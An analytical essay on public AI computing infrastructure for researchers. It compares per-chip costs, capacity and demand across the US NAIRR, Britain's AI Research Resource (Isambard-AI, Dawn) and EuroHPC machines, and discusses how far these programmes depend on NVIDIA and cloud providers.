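In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that buying hardware cost about half as much as renting it on demand, and they used this estimate to call for a government-funded computing cloud for academics. Their prices, such as about $20,000 for a server with eight consumer GPUs, are now out of date. Even in 2019, their lowest rental estimate was less than the purchase price, because it assumed cheap machines that the cloud company could take back at any time. Buying was cheaper than that only if other projects used the hardware afterwards.

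The same reasoning applies to newer machines, using a simple formula:

cost per hour of use = price per chip ÷ (hours in service × share of time in use)

Britain's fastest supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million (about $300 million) and has about 5,500 NVIDIA chips, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). That is about $55,000 per chip. If the machine lasts five years and is busy 90% of the time, an hour on one chip costs about $1.40. Massed Compute charged $2.73 an hour for an H100, a broadly similar chip.

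Renting and owning would cost the same if Isambard were busy about 46% of the time. That figure would be higher if the £225 million does not include electricity and staff, or if the government negotiated a lower rent, as it probably could with such a large order. Isambard is busy more than 90% of the time, so the argument for pooled hardware still holds for steady use. It is weaker for a laboratory whose machines sit idle between deadlines.

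### NAIRR after its pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, combining existing public machines with company donations. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's tasks listed in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) include running a national portal, supporting users and coordinating suppliers, but none involves buying GPUs.

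Bruch reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Both figures are small relative to the field, since Gil and Jha cite more than 49,000 AI publications from the United States in 2021.

Dahan's January 2026 list of federally supported machines includes 1,360 H100-generation chips, about 900 A100s and about 1,200 older or less powerful NVIDIA GPUs. They are spread across about a dozen systems, some of which also serve researchers outside NAIRR.

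The pilot's nominal computing capacity was larger at the start. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that one machine, Summit, made up about 87.5% of the total, although NAIRR projects could use only a limited part of its time. Summit had more than 27,500 GPUs. Its owner, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, shut it down in November 2024.

Evidence on unmet demand is old and incomplete. A NAIRR Pilot presentation from around March 2025 reports more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. The other 250 or so may include requests still under review, and the figures leave out people who never applied. Route Fifty (2021) reported a think tank's finding that, across all scientific computing, demand for time on machines funded by NSF and the Department of Energy was three times their capacity.

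It is also unclear how much of NAIRR goes to language research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some language projects but doesn't give their share of the total. One is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models on a public cluster. This could help laboratories whose own GPUs can't fit such models. In another, a team in Louisiana tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. NAIRR publishes an abstract for every project, so someone could count how many study language.

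In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for state and regional hubs that will add to NAIRR. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by Granted, which sells grant-writing software, describes plans for about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million. NSF will pay for coordination and training, and the members of each hub will supply the computers. Proposals were due on 4 November, so the hubs are unlikely to have given researchers any computing time yet.

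The other addition is Nexus, a machine that Georgia Tech opened in October with $20 million from NSF (Georgia Tech, 2026). At least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers across the country through ACCESS, the programme that already allocates time on many public machines. $20 million would buy fewer than 400 chips at Isambard's price per chip.

### What the British evaluation found

The first stage of the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost £250 million and paid for Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. In November 2026, the government published the programme's first official evaluation, by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said AIRR had led to innovations, new products or new services.

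The machines had enough capacity to meet demand during the period London Economics studied, but the evaluators already saw signs of a shortage, particularly as a government venture fund began giving start-ups computing time. According to Olson, some applicants to Isambard were asking for ten times the available computing time by December 2026. About three-quarters of Isambard's time goes to academic research and the rest to companies. A government committee decides who gets access, and applications are ranked by quality and checked against government priorities.

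The evaluation surveyed people who had used AIRR, and they have good reason to praise a free service. A survey of rejected applicants would provide better evidence of unmet demand. Olson cites a separate survey from May 2026 in which 87% of Isambard's users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. This strongly supports the programme, though it also relies on users' own judgement.

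A report by the consultancy Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. National facilities account for just under a third of academics' use. Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents people who already use these facilities.

Technopolis also estimates demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, but the 15% cannot be a share of that total. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, and Isambard could supply at most 48 million a year running nonstop. The 15% may apply only to the users surveyed.

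According to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), the British government has committed £1 billion to increase AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Britain will need some of that increase just to keep up, since Isambard fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings in a year and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. NLP researchers will also face more competition for computing time. Technopolis found that research referring to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years.

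### Europe's shared machines

The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Three of its largest machines are LUMI in Finland, with about 12,000 AMD GPUs; Leonardo in Italy, with nearly 14,000 NVIDIA GPUs; and JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. Each has more than twice as many chips as Isambard.

JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, has a budget of about €500 million, including several years of running costs. That is about €21,000 per chip, less than half of what Britain paid per chip for Isambard, although the two budgets cover different things. EuroHPC and the host country each allocate a share of the machine's time. Researchers apply to EuroHPC through calls for proposals, some specifically for AI.

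In 2024, a European competition awarded four companies a total of 8 million computing hours on the public supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo to build language models. The hours went to European developers rather than university laboratories, but academics can benefit if the companies release their models.

### 5,500 chips against 220,000

Olson compares Isambard's 5,500 chips with the more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, about 40 times as many, that Anthropic can use at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. If Britain expanded AIRR twentyfold using chips of the same speed, it would have about 110,000 in 2030, about half as many as Anthropic can use at that one site now.

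The table estimates how long these machines would take to train three models, using the usual formula for training computation. It assumes that every chip reaches 40% of an H100's maximum speed. The last row corresponds to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

| Model | 1% of Isambard (55 chips) | All of Isambard | 220,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1 year | 4 days | 2 hours |
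| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 years | 33 days | 20 hours |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 55 years | 200 days | 5 days |

Real training would take longer because chips fail and have to wait for data from one another, especially in the largest cluster. Anthropic may also need many of its chips to serve customers.

A project with 1% of Isambard could still train a model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens in about a day, compared with 42 days on four A100s, so a team could compare two mixes of training text, with three runs each, in a week.

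The same comparison with 8-billion-parameter models and 15 trillion tokens would take six years. With 70-billion-parameter models, it would occupy all of Isambard for more than six months. Researchers therefore cannot run controlled experiments on how models of commercial size learn. Gil and Jha describe several such questions as out of reach for most academics, including which parts of the training text produce abilities such as reasoning, and how models trained on slightly different texts store the same knowledge. They warn that small models may not give representative answers.

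Most researchers don't need so many chips. Gil and Jha estimate that pre-training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, but four to eight H100s are typically enough to fine-tune or run an existing one. A public programme could therefore meet the needs of most NLP researchers without matching Anthropic's cluster. A few selected teams may get much more through a NAIRR partnership that, according to Granted, gives them access to thousands of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips.

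### What companies contribute to NAIRR

A public programme can depend on companies for donations, models and chips. NSF counts 28 private contributors to NAIRR. When the pilot started, NVIDIA pledged $30 million in computing and software, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for its models. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) announced a gift of one million H100 hours, worth about $2.7 million at Massed Compute's price.

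Companies can stop contributing to NAIRR. In both September 2025 and January 2026, it listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". NSF-funded machines remained available, as did Microsoft's cloud and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers can spend a public allocation on a commercial API, which makes a closed model free to them but does not keep it running. Michael and Middelkoop give a sample request, labeled "Excellent", for $16,000 of GPT-4o tokens to answer questions on a website with around a million users a month. (The request lists a monthly cost of $1,335, but at its stated prices the cost should be $1,375.) A year-long award that began in January 2026 would have outlasted the first version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI planned to shut down that October.

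Company representatives also help match projects to resources, because every supplier has a seat on the committee that does the matching. Reviewers select the projects before this step, and applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies. A team planning a critical study of an open-weight model could use this option, but not one that needed OpenAI's API for a critical study of GPT.

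Public machines depend on companies for chips too. NVIDIA made all the GPUs on Dahan's list of federally supported machines, though the list also includes small numbers of other AI processors from companies such as Intel and Cerebras. LUMI's AMD chips show that a public buyer can avoid NVIDIA, but AMD is another American company.

### Whether public money strengthens the suppliers

Critics argue that these programmes give the dominant companies public money and a reputation for serving science. In 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, objected that the plan for NAIRR could entrench large technology companies by making researchers rely on their infrastructure. Donations raise a similar concern, because a student who learns to work on Microsoft's cloud with free credits may later spend grant money to keep using it.

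Britain has a similar debate. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports concern that NVIDIA's investment in British AI safety research could make the country more dependent on American technology. The investment is separate from AIRR, but Isambard already runs on NVIDIA's chips.

Defenders reply that governments cannot afford to do without companies. NSF argues that combining public investment with companies' newest tools produces innovation faster than either side could alone. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 study that NSF commissioned, finds that the number of users and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment. It recommends partnerships with suppliers and other government agencies. Olson adds that independence is a matter of degree, since even NVIDIA relies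 on a Taiwanese manufacturer that uses Dutch equipment.

Critics are right that public programmes send money to the same suppliers, but a supplier has much less control over chips it has sold than over a service it runs. NVIDIA profits from Isambard, yet it does not decide who uses the machine or which models they run, and it cannot raise the price of chips Britain already owns. A NAIRR project that runs on OpenAI's API has none of these protections.

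Programmes could therefore gain independence without making their own chips, by spending more on machines they control and running open-weight models on them for researchers. Gil and Jha recommend freely accessible open models partly because commercial APIs can be costly. They also want agencies to negotiate stable long-term prices for the commercial services researchers still need. Neither step would help someone studying GPT or Claude itself.
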